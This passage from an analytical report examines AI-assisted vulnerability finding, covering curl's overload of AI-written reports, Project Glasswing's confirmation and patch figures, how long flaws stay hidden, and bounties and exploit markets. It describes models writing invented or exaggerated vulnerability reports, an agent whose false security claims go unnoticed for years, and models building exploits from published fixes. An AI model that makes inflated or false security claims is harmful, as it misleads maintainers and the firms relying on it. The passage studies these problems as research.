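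According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. By the time curl ended the bounty in January 2026, the share of reports that were accurate had fallen from one in six to one in 20 to 30, according to the summary in daily.dev's *cURL’s Daniel Stenberg*.

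The quality of the reports then recovered quickly. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), about 15 to 16 percent of the reports after that described confirmed vulnerabilities, although nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

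Ending the reward may have driven away people who were guessing for money, and the AI tools also improved at about the same time. curl's figures alone aren't enough to separate the two causes. But maintainers of dozens of other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better tools explain much of it.

Better reports have not reduced the work of assessing them. In May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). Stenberg says each report takes "hours to days" to assess, and better ones take longer. At five hours each, seven reports a week would occupy one person full time. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

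A maintainer can reject an invented report by showing that the function it describes doesn't exist. It is harder to decide whether a real defect is also a vulnerability. Before November, about 43 percent of the year's reports to curl described what the team calls "just a bug". Even experienced maintainers change their minds about this. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, confirms a seventh vulnerability for the next release and, the same afternoon, withdraws it as an ordinary bug.

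The curl team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities. The CVE Program has an appeals process, so if the team refuses a CVE number for a real flaw, somebody else will assign one. In July 2026, the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to recover. Since 26 October, they have handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help judge a report or look for related flaws. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users install the fix, so the team still handles more serious flaws in private.

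Stenberg lists the Linux kernel among 28 examples of projects with the same overload. Its developers receive sensitive reports on a private security mailing list. Privacy protects users until a flaw is fixed, but it also prevents people running the same AI tool from seeing that someone else has already reported what they found. The developers then have to recognise the duplicates themselves, which can be hard when two reports describe different symptoms of one mistake.

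### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, is the largest public attempt to find vulnerabilities with AI. Selected organisations use Mythos to examine their own software, while Anthropic uses Mythos and other Claude models to scan open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results of its own scans on a dashboard. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

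| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

Six outside firms hired by Anthropic try to reproduce each finding and judge whether it is real. When the dashboard opened in May, they had confirmed 90.8 percent of the findings they had reviewed. The rate is now 94.2 percent, but we can't infer from it how many of the other 31,590 candidates are real, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, and the rest could be confirmed at a higher or lower rate.

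Anthropic also sent most of the reports (3,225 of 5,087) to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything it had. The firms had reviewed the other 1,862.

### What a "true positive" is

Anthropic's "true positive rate" is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged real. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the attack falls outside the project's threat model. Anthropic says it learns what maintainers think only after they have seen a report, and it calls the rate just one proxy for impact. The rate mostly measures whether a finding can be reproduced, and is weaker evidence of whether the flaw is new and serious.

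The 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl in November provide a useful comparison:

| The curl team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91 percent) identified real defects, which is close to the rate on the dashboard. Only 5 (11 percent) identified vulnerabilities, so the accuracy of the reports depends on which claim we check. In the finding that was completely wrong, the recommended fix would have replaced correct code with code that had the reported vulnerability.

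Results from one project can't show whether the other findings would be confirmed. curl is unusually well tested, and Stenberg notes that the team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. He thinks the reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

### Agreement on severity

Claude rates each finding as low, medium, high or critical, and the outside firms give their own ratings. The two ratings matched exactly for 88.0 percent of the 1,868 findings in Anthropic's comparison and were at most one level apart for 97.9 percent.

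The firms rated 65 percent of these findings "high", so a model that rated every finding "high" would have agreed with them that often. Claude did considerably better, but it was much less reliable when it rated findings "critical", the most serious category. The firms agreed with 170 of those 302 ratings and lowered 110 to "high".

The comparison probably also overstates Claude's accuracy, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By May, the firms had reviewed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent of them real, but only 62.4 percent both real and high or critical. Of the findings that Claude rated high or critical in the November comparison, the firms also rated 96 percent high or critical. Much of the difference may come from leaving out findings that the firms had rejected or downgraded.

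Maintainers are harder to convince. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgment without expert guidance. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. If so, many of these disagreements are about how people use the software, and a better proof of concept wouldn't resolve them.

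### How many flaws have maintainers patched?

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the true positive rate, though a slower one. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported. Anthropic said the figure was low because the 90-day period had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

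Garrity, the project's most persistent critic, works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings, which is 15 more than in September. The dashboard total rose by 208, from 421 in early September to 629 in November. Many details in the ledger stay hidden until the disclosure period ends, which may account for some of the gap, but Anthropic doesn't reconcile the two totals on its pages.

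VulnCheck also divides the number of fixes by all 37,966 findings, which makes the project look worse than it is, because maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. By Anthropic's own count, about one in eight of the flaws it had reported had a patch. That share is still small, and it can't show whether the other reports are false, unimportant or waiting for someone to have time to fix them.

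Duplicates are another problem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of reported findings fell from October to November because many turned out to duplicate Anthropic's other findings. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the September ledger and about 1,670 in November. Delay creates more duplicates. Garrity found 18 flaws that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, though those findings may have been correct when Claude made them.

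### Can outsiders check the figures?

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) thought in June that something about the data was "fishy". He found it strange that so few flaws had been patched, and called it a big problem that Anthropic wouldn't release the details and expected people to trust it.

Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's ledger is a partial solution. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the full record of the finding. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash, but changing even one letter of the record would change the hash. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the record, and anyone can check whether it matches the hash.

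A match shows that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since it published the hash, but not that the finding is real. To check that, an outsider has to follow the steps for reproducing the flaw, which the published record can include. The match also doesn't prove the date in the ledger, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published.

The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, so about four fifths of the candidates had no entry. Schneier's objection therefore still applies to most of the findings. Anthropic could answer much of it by letting an independent reviewer choose a random sample of the unpublished findings and examine them in confidence. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* asked Anthropic to comment on Garrity's similar criticisms, but had received no response when it published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet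 Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

Outsiders can check even less of what the project's partners find. The partners found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July, according to the CNA news report *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners may publish their findings, but each can decide how much to reveal.

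OpenAI and Trail of Bits' programme, Patch the Planet, emphasises repairs. We can't directly compare the 64 code changes it proposed in its first week with Glasswing's 37,966 candidates, which are unchecked findings, or with Glasswing's 629 patches, which maintainers have accepted. A proposed change can save maintainers from writing the fix themselves, but they still have to confirm the flaw and review the code. Many of Anthropic's reports to curl also came with patches. Stenberg found a few of these patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix.

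### The cost of each confirmed flaw

Suppose a team receives 1,000 findings and spends three hours checking each one, or 3,000 hours in total. If 10 percent of the findings are real, the team confirms 100 flaws, which is 30 hours of checking per flaw. If 90 percent are real, it confirms 900 flaws in the same time, or 3 hours and 20 minutes per flaw. In general, the checking time per confirmed flaw is the time needed to check one finding divided by the share of findings that are real.

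The table applies the same three hours to the shares reported for curl.

| Reports | Share that are real | Checking per real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| To curl, shortly before the bounty ended | 3–5% | 60–90 hours |
| Invented example | 10% | 30 hours |
| Anthropic's 45 reports to curl | 11% | 27 hours |
| To curl, spring 2026 | 15–16% | 19–20 hours |
| Invented example | 90% | 3.3 hours |

Three hours is an assumption, and it is probably too long for an invented report and too short for many good ones. The estimate in the first row may therefore be too high, and the estimates in the other rows too low.

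When a higher share of findings is real, the team spends fewer hours checking per confirmed flaw, but it still spends 3,000 hours on checking in total and then has more flaws to repair. If each repair takes four hours, the total is 3,400 hours when 10 percent of the findings are real and 6,600 hours when 90 percent are. This is why accurate reports could exhaust curl's maintainers more than invented ones could.

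Stenberg quotes Contrast Security's estimate of the cost of checking the 3,560 findings from its $315 scan. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. At three hours each and the same hourly wage, it would cost about $770,000.

Anthropic's backlog is larger still. At three hours each, the 31,590 candidates that the outside firms haven't reviewed would take one person about 95,000 hours, or more than 50 years of work. The backlog is also growing. On 8 October, Anthropic reported more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 manual reviews, according to Poireault. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard showed almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

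Projects can reduce the burden on maintainers by making finders do more of the work. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, requires a working demonstration with a report. This rule would have stopped many of the invented reports to curl, since nobody can demonstrate a crash in a function that doesn't exist. It is less useful against newer reports because writing a demonstration, which used to be difficult, now takes "just a prompt or two", according to Stenberg. A demonstration also can't show whether a bug is a vulnerability, and a strict rule could exclude real flaws that are hard to trigger, such as Zenbleed.

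Finders could help by stating which attacker they have in mind, what access that attacker starts with and what more the attack lets them do. A maintainer could then compare these assumptions with the project's threat model before running anything. Shorter reports would also save time. The reports curl receives now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. Stenberg would prefer the first paragraph to be a brief explanation of the problem written by a person.

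Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects shifts triage to the maintainers of projects that choose to join. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck and gets reports to people who know the code, but many of them are already overloaded. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so minor.

### When a report is closed without a verdict

Some teams close or shelve findings without fully verifying them, which is understandable when findings arrive faster than anyone can check them. In a vendor's November 2026 survey of 214 people, nearly half of the teams at large firms did this. The survey is small, and its respondents may not be typical.

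Suppose the team with 1,000 findings has time to check only 500, chosen at random, and closes the others. It will close about 50 real flaws if 10 percent of the findings are real, and about 450 if 90 percent are. Teams can do better by checking the most serious findings first, but then they depend on severity ratings that may come from the same model that produced the findings.

A team may close a report for reasons unrelated to whether its claim is true. When someone sends curl a minor vulnerability through HackerOne, the team closes the report and asks the sender to resubmit it on GitHub. Anthropic marks a ledger entry as withdrawn if the finding was wrong, if it duplicated a known issue, or if an edit gave it a new hash. So VulnCheck's count of 419 withdrawn entries isn't a count of false claims.

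A team that records why it closed each report can tell the reports it judged harmless from those nobody checked, which need their own label. curl's public labels separate reports the team is still assessing from those it has judged harmless, and anyone with a convincing argument can ask for a new assessment. If the file-sharing firm closes the export-page report because the script used an administrator's account, ordinary customers will still be able to read file 1042.

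## How long a false claim of security can go unnoticed

If the file-sharing firm wrongly closes the report about its export page, its claim that customers can't read each other's files stays false until somebody finds the flaw again, which could take years. The faster people usually find such flaws, the more the firm can learn from a period without new reports.

### Lifetime, time to patch and time to attack

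Suppose the firm also sells the service as a program that clients run on their own servers. The agent adds the faulty export page in January 2026. A researcher reports the flaw in January 2030. The firm publishes a fix in February, and the slowest client installs it in June.

A vulnerability's lifetime runs from its introduction to its discovery or repair, so this one lasted about four years. The time to patch starts only when someone reports the flaw. It was one month for the firm and five months for its slowest client. The time to attack is how long attackers need to build a working exploit once they learn of the flaw, for example from the published fix. Patching faster in 2030 would not have shortened the four years when the firm's claim was false and nobody had noticed.

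Not all studies use "lifetime" this way. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) uses it for the period when a flaw is public but possibly unfixed, which is closer to the time taken to patch a flaw.

### How long flaws have stayed hidden

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined the fixes for 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and the encryption library OpenSSL. For 1,171 of the CVEs, existing records showed which change had introduced the flaw. For the rest, the researchers estimated the date of that change from the project's version history. A single estimate could be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out in the average. When tested on the flaws with known dates, the method overstated the average lifetime of 1,248 days by 117 days.

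The average lifetime of a flaw across all the projects was 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was about three years. The average was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and seven in OpenSSL. Within a project, the type of flaw made no clear difference to its lifetime. GitHub also found that flaws in open-source projects go undetected for more than four years, according to Help Net Security's *Open source vulnerabilities go undetected for over four years*.

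In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied flaws that their finders had kept secret, using a private group's data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. These figures don't include the time each flaw was in the code before the group found it.

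Ablon and Bogart also measured rediscovery, where someone else independently finds the same flaw. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the group's collection. Over all 14 years, the share was 40 percent. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the yearly rate was low because people who sell or use exploits search in different places and use different methods than people who publish what they find.

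Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, did not accept these numbers and put the average life closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The RAND data partly support him, because exploits the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. Rediscoveries can also happen close together. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went undiscovered for three years before two separate teams found it within days of each other, according to *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017).

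The newest figures are for the Linux kernel. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, examined 6,464 CVEs and found a median of 5.4 years between a flaw's introduction and its repair. The kernel's developers maintain several older versions alongside the current one, and the study counts each version separately, so a flaw fixed in one version can still count as unrepaired in another. The median was 3.0 years in the newest version studied and 7.3 in the oldest. It was also longer for flaws rated "critical" than for those rated "low", although both groups were small.

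In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) reports a much shorter average of 2.1 years, with a median of about eight months. The two results measure different things, because this analysis, published on an investor's blog, covers 125,183 kernel bugs of every kind, only 158 of which have CVE numbers. Even the CVEs include many harmless bugs, because the kernel's developers assign a number to anything that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result".

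False repair claims can last just as long. Qu describes a developer who fixed one bug in the kernel's network-filtering code in 2006 and introduced another in the same change. The new bug remained for 19 years, partly because triggering it required repeating one particular test for about 20 minutes. In another case, a maintainer tightened a check in January 2024 without having found a way to crash the program. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the new check.

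### Counting only what someone has found

All of these averages leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. This makes Qu's figures misleading as a measure of improvement. Bugs introduced in 2010 had an average life of 9.9 years, and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8 years, about a twelfth as long. But Qu collected the data in January 2026, when no bug from 2022 could have been more than about four years old. Any that will survive for ten years were still hidden and so missing from the average.

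Qu considers it fairer to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 31 percent for bugs introduced in 2014 to 69 percent for those introduced in 2022. That comparison has the same weakness, because each figure is a share of the bugs found so far. If developers introduced 1,000 bugs in 2022 and found 300 within a year and another 135 by January 2026, the share found within a year would be 300 out of 435, or 69 percent. It would fall to 30 percent if the other 565 turned up later.

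Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the vulnerabilities fixed each year was rising by about 43 days a year. They thought it more plausible that developers were introducing flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than that developers were running out of new flaws and working through the old ones. They thought the second explanation unlikely because the overall pattern of lifetimes had kept its shape while stretching towards higher ages.

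### What a quiet year is worth

The firm can use the average time a flaw stays hidden to work out how much a year with no flaws found should reassure it. Suppose hidden flaws are found at a constant rate and stay hidden for four years on average. The chance that a flaw is still hidden after t years is then e^(−t/4). After one year this is about 0.78, so about 22 percent of flaws would have been found.

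Suppose the firm starts by assuming a 50% chance that its service has such a flaw. Then, of 1,000 similar services, 500 have one hidden flaw each and 500 have none.

1. During the first year, about 111 of the 500 flaws come to light, and 389 stay hidden.
2. The 500 sound services have a quiet year too, so 889 services have had no bad news.
3. Of those 889, 389 are flawed, which is 44 percent.

A quiet year should therefore lower the firm's estimate that a service has a hidden flaw only from 50 to 44 percent. After four quiet years, 184 of the 684 services that are still quiet have a hidden flaw, so the estimate is 27 percent. The estimate takes almost 12 quiet years to fall below 5 percent. When a 90-day security claim expires without incident, the estimate has fallen only from 50 to about 48 percent.

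If the firm's initial estimate were 80 percent instead of 50, a quiet year would lower it only to 76 percent. A quiet year lowers the estimate more if flawed services tend to have many flaws, since any one of them could be discovered. With five independent flaws in each flawed service, the estimate would fall from 50 to 22 percent.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the constant rate describes flaw lifetimes of up to about 5,000 days well, which covers 98 percent of their data. But their data include only flaws that people eventually found, so it is still an assumption that hidden flaws will be found at the same rate.

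### When nobody is looking

A year without a reported flaw is evidence of security only if someone was likely to find and report any flaw that existed. If nobody examines the export page, no flaw will be reported whether or not the service is secure, so the firm should still put the chance of a flaw at 50 percent however many years pass.

The table shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions, always starting from even odds and one flaw per flawed service.

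| How flaws come to light | Exposed in the first year | Chance of a flaw after one quiet year | After four quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is looking | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Half the flaws are in places nobody examines; the rest have a mean life of four years | 11% | 47% | 41% |
| All have a mean life of four years | 22% | 44% | 27% |
| All have a mean life of one year | 63% | 27% | 2% |

In the second row, the estimate never falls below 33 percent, however long the firm waits. But a researcher who studied the flaws discovered in those services would eventually measure a mean life of four years, the same as in the third row. Data on known flaws therefore can't show which row applies.

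Alexopoulos and colleagues considered the objection that old code looks clean only because nobody examines it, but they doubted that people search old code very differently from even older code. This is a reasonable answer for Firefox or the Linux kernel, which many people search, though attention is uneven even there. In Qu's data, bugs in the kernel's code for CAN, a specialised kind of network, lasted 4.2 years on average, while those in a part that developers fuzz heavily lasted 1.1 years. The firm's service is closer to the CAN code, or worse, since outsiders can't read its source code and have little reason to study it.

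People may also find the flaw and keep it to themselves. In the RAND study, at least one group had a working exploit for an average of 6.9 years before the flaw became public. To interpret its own year without reports, the firm needs to know who searched the service, how thoroughly, and whether they would have told anyone.

### Whether AI shortens the delay

Models can search old code that people have neglected, so they might expose false claims much sooner. The number of vulnerabilities fixed in the Linux kernel is the clearest sign of this. TechSpot (2026) reports that releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 CVEs each. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number jumped to roughly 1,200 in version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in version 7.2. It attributes the rise to AI and notes that some of the flaws may have been hidden for years. The kernel's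 broad definition of a CVE doesn't explain the jump, because the project adopted it in 2024 and the count stayed roughly level until 2026.

Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* says that most of these flaws are of lower priority and often in old or obscure driver code. This is encouraging about how long flaws go unnoticed, because they are being found even in code that few people read.

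Rediscovery also seems to have become more common. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools and finding the same bugs at the same time. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* (2026) reports that the kernel's private security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. The developers now treat a bug found with AI as if it were already public. If one person's tool can find a flaw, another person's probably can too. RAND's 5.7 percent a year is therefore probably too low for flaws that current models can recognise, but other flaws may stay hidden as long as before.

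Attacks have also become faster, though that delay is separate from the time a false claim goes unnoticed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports how quickly Anthropic's models could turn a published fix into an exploit for the flaw it repaired. Mythos Preview succeeded for 8 of 18 Firefox patches, the first in under an hour. The paper cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Anthropic ran the new tests itself, on one component of Firefox rather than the whole browser, and a real attack would need further steps. Even so, Firefox users waited a median of 19 days for a published fix to be released.

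Attackers may sometimes not need to see the fix to find the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. But a rumour can help an attacker only after somebody has discovered the flaw, so this doesn't show that the original discovery came any sooner.

The delay may not have shortened everywhere. The figures for 2026 come mainly from famous open-source projects, which people were already checking for vulnerabilities. Private code like the firm's benefits only if someone runs a model on it. Even then, a model's finding doesn't expose a false claim until someone triages it.

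Modern fuzzers, which arrived about ten years ago, are a useful precedent. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average lifetime of memory flaws in Linux to rise at first, as fuzzers uncovered very old ones, and then to fall. They saw neither change. Researchers kept finding old flaws in the kernel's USB code years after fuzzing began there, because each new technique reached parts that earlier ones had missed. AI could produce a similar series of discoveries. The average age of repaired flaws could then rise even during real progress, so it would be better to track the flaws introduced in a given year and measure how quickly they are found.

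Agents also seem to write code faster than people review it, since most of their pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* had no recorded review. Suppose a company introduces 100 flaws a year and they stay hidden for four years on average. In the long run, about 400 flaws are hidden at any time. If AI cuts that average to one year but agents write four times as much code with the same rate of flaws, about 400 are still hidden. The company's software is then no safer overall, even though false claims are exposed sooner.

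### Judging a model that is no longer in use

A firm would like to decide whether to trust an agent by checking whether its past claims were true. The delay in discovering false claims makes this difficult because models change quickly. Xiao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and by November CWE-bench included results for Opus 5.5.

Suppose the firm uses a model for six months, and the model makes 100 false security claims at a steady pace. If the flaws go unnoticed for four years on average, only about 6 will be found before the firm replaces the model. If the average is one year, about 21 will be found. Most of the evidence about the model will therefore arrive after the firm has stopped using it. The claims exposed early may also be unrepresentative, since they probably involve the flaws that are easiest to find.

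The delay also makes newer models look better than they are. Suppose two models each made 100 false claims, one four years ago and the other one year ago. With a mean life of four years, people will have exposed about 63 of the older model's claims and 22 of the newer one's. The newer model seems almost three times as reliable, although both made the same number of false claims. A fair comparison would count only the claims exposed within a year of being made, and people would need to have searched both models' code equally hard.

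The firm can still use late evidence if it records which model wrote each part of the service and what that model claimed. When someone finds a flaw in the export page in 2030, the firm can look for the same mistake in everything else that page's model wrote, including code whose security nobody has questioned.

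## Ways to settle a claim by a fixed date

A firm that has to decide this month whether to release its service can't wait years for hidden flaws to be found. It can instead agree with its clients on a procedure for settling the security claim by a set date. The agreement has to name the event that decides the claim, the judge who rules on whether it happened, the deadline, and the stake, meaning what each side gains or loses.

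"The service is secure" names none of these. A version that does might read:

> By noon on 31 March, nobody will have shown the judge a request that lets an ordinary account read another user's unshared file on the test copy of revision 212. The judge is an engineer whom the firm and its clients chose together. The firm has deposited $20,000 with her. The first person to show such a request receives the money. If nobody does, the firm gets it back.

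This claim will be settled on 31 March however secure the code is, because it depends only on whether somebody has shown such a request by then. If somebody has, the service is insecure under the stated threat model. If nobody has, the firm keeps its money, but the code may still have the flaw. How much the firm learns from that outcome depends on who had a reason to look for one.

### Bounties

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for vulnerabilities. A payout from a competent judge is good evidence that the vulnerability is real. An unclaimed bounty shows only that nobody had a vulnerability they were willing to sell at that price.

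A reward often goes unclaimed because nobody has looked for a flaw. A 160-hour search of the file-sharing service costs about $11,520 in labour, so a specialist who thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw would need a reward of more than $115,200 to expect a profit. A $20,000 reward might not persuade any specialist to start. If an agent could do the same search for $500, any reward above $5,000 would be enough.

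The security company zkSecurity argues that the cost of finding and exploiting bugs is falling exponentially. If so, the same reward pays for more searching each year, and a month in which nobody claims it is better evidence of security now than it was three years ago. A reward that went unclaimed in the past is also weak evidence of what attackers can afford to look for today.

Someone may also have found a flaw and chosen to exploit it rather than report it. Before the attack on the lending service Euler, the auditor Sherlock had offered $500,000 for critical vulnerabilities, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). Euler's own bounty announcement gives a maximum of $1 million, also sponsored by Sherlock. The attacker took $197 million, at least 197 times either reward.

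Bounties can still help by changing who finds a flaw first. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) model a race between ethical and malicious hackers in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*. In their model, a reward draws more effort from the ethical hackers and makes them more likely to find a severe flaw first. That is a reason to offer a bounty, but the firm won't learn from it how many flaws are left.

The company that pays a bounty often also judges the reports. Dataconomy's *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (2026) describes a dispute at Cosmos Labs, a blockchain developer whose bounty submissions had risen by 900 percent, to between 20 and 50 a day. After a researcher complained publicly, the company's co-chief executive replied that the report described a bug but was "not a security vulnerability". He may well have been right, but a company that saves money by rejecting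 reports is a poor judge of them. Honest judges can also run out of time, as curl's did before the project ended its bounty.

### Vulnerability markets

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using rewards to measure security. He defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Suppose the firm pays $20,000 for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. By Schechter's reasoning, breaking its service now costs at least $20,000, because anyone who could find a flaw for less would have sold it to the firm. If the firm buys a working exploit against a rival's service for $5,000, breaking that service costs at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same exploit.

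The upper limit is the more reliable of the two, because it depends on an actual purchase. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) reports that Russian hackers were charging $4,000 in late 2005 for an exploit of a flaw in how Windows displayed certain images, according to a researcher at the security company Kaspersky. Anyone with $4,000 could therefore attack Windows users. The flaw might have cost more than that to find, since the hackers could sell the exploit repeatedly.

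The comparison with the rival holds only until the rival repairs its flaw. Schechter therefore suggested that a trusted third party confirm the purchase without telling the rival what the flaw was. The firm would win its argument, but the rival's customers would stay exposed to a flaw the rival could have fixed.

A fixed reward also overpays for flaws that are easy to find. Schechter proposed starting with a low reward and raising it over time. Suppose Alice can find a flaw at a cost of $400 and Bob can find it at a cost of $900. Alice profits once the reward passes $400 and would like to wait for more, but if she waits until it passes $900, Bob may claim it first. The firm therefore pays between $400 and $900, and can estimate from the price roughly how hard the flaw was to find.

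Ozment (2004) pointed out in *Bug Auctions* that this is a kind of auction and worked out how each side could cheat. A firm could accept a report and then refuse to pay by claiming that someone else had already sent it, or could understate how serious the flaw was. Like Schechter, Ozment would have a trusted third party decide whether a report is new and how serious the flaw is, but he adds that this party should hold the prize money from the start. Each report must include a program that exploits the flaw, so that an outsider who doesn't know the code can check the report quickly.

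Some kinds of cheating are harder to stop. An engineer could plant a flaw and share the reward with a friend who reports it. A firm whose reward had grown too large for its comfort could have someone report a planted flaw, which would reset the reward to its starting value. Ozment relies mainly on the firm's concern for its reputation to prevent this, and accepts that there is no real defence if the firm no longer cares about its reputation.

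Cost is another obstacle. Reports often surge after release because customers use software in ways its testers didn't anticipate. At $20,000 each, 30 valid reports would cost the firm $600,000. Customers may also take frequent repairs as a sign of bad code, while a rival that offers no reward appears to have no flaws.

Even an honest and well-funded market gives only limited assurance. Ozment reasoned that a product can safely protect information whose total value, across all its customers, is no greater than the unclaimed reward. If 1,000 clients each store files worth $1,000 to a thief, the total is $1 million, and a $20,000 reward is far too small. Ozment expected the reward to be too small for almost any widely used product, though he noted that thieves can't always turn stolen information into money. He saw the reward mainly as a way to compare products.

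Rainer Böhme (not the Böhme who wrote *STADS*) compared several kinds of vulnerability market in 2006. One of them, the exploit derivative, is close to a bet on a security claim. ddanchev (2006) quotes his example, a contract that pays 100 euros on 30 June 2006 if a "remote root exploit" exists for one exact version of the login program ssh on a defined platform. Such an exploit gives an attacker full control of a computer over a network.

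If people trade this contract at 20 euros, they put the chance of a payout at about 20 percent. Someone with a secret exploit could buy 1,000 contracts for 20,000 euros, reveal the exploit and collect 100,000 euros, so the market also rewards disclosure. A judge can't observe that no exploit exists, so the contract has to pay if somebody has demonstrated one by the date. Its price therefore reflects how likely people think such a demonstration is. The market also needs sellers, who may stay away if they suspect that the buyers already have an exploit.

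Böhme favoured exploit derivatives and insurance over the other markets he examined, according to Financial Cryptography. He thought derivatives gave a more timely signal than insurance and had lower transaction costs. He described this as a starting point for discussion, since he had compared the designs by argument, without data on how they performed.

### Bounties as a measure of agents

Researchers also use past bounties to put a price on what agents can do. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 flaws from 25 real systems, for which organisations had paid bounties of between $10 and $30,485. One flaw let a user delete another user's project because the program never checked who owned it, much like the flaw with numbered links in the file-sharing service.

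The benchmark scores a claimed discovery by running the agent's exploit on the flawed program and on repaired versions. The exploit counts if it works on the flawed program and fails on at least one repaired version, which ties it to a particular flaw. The benchmark also accepts an exploit that visibly damages the running system, for example by making the server unavailable.

OpenAI's Codex with the model o3, now long outdated, found flaws in 12.5 percent of the tasks, worth $3,720 in bounties, and repaired flaws in 90 percent, worth $14,152. The largest bounty was more than twice the total for the repairs, so the agent can't have repaired that flaw, which readers couldn't tell from the 90 percent success rate alone. But each organisation chooses what bounties to pay, so two equally dangerous flaws can earn very different amounts. The standard for repairs was also weak, since they only had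 to stop a supplied exploit and keep the existing checks passing.

### Audit contests

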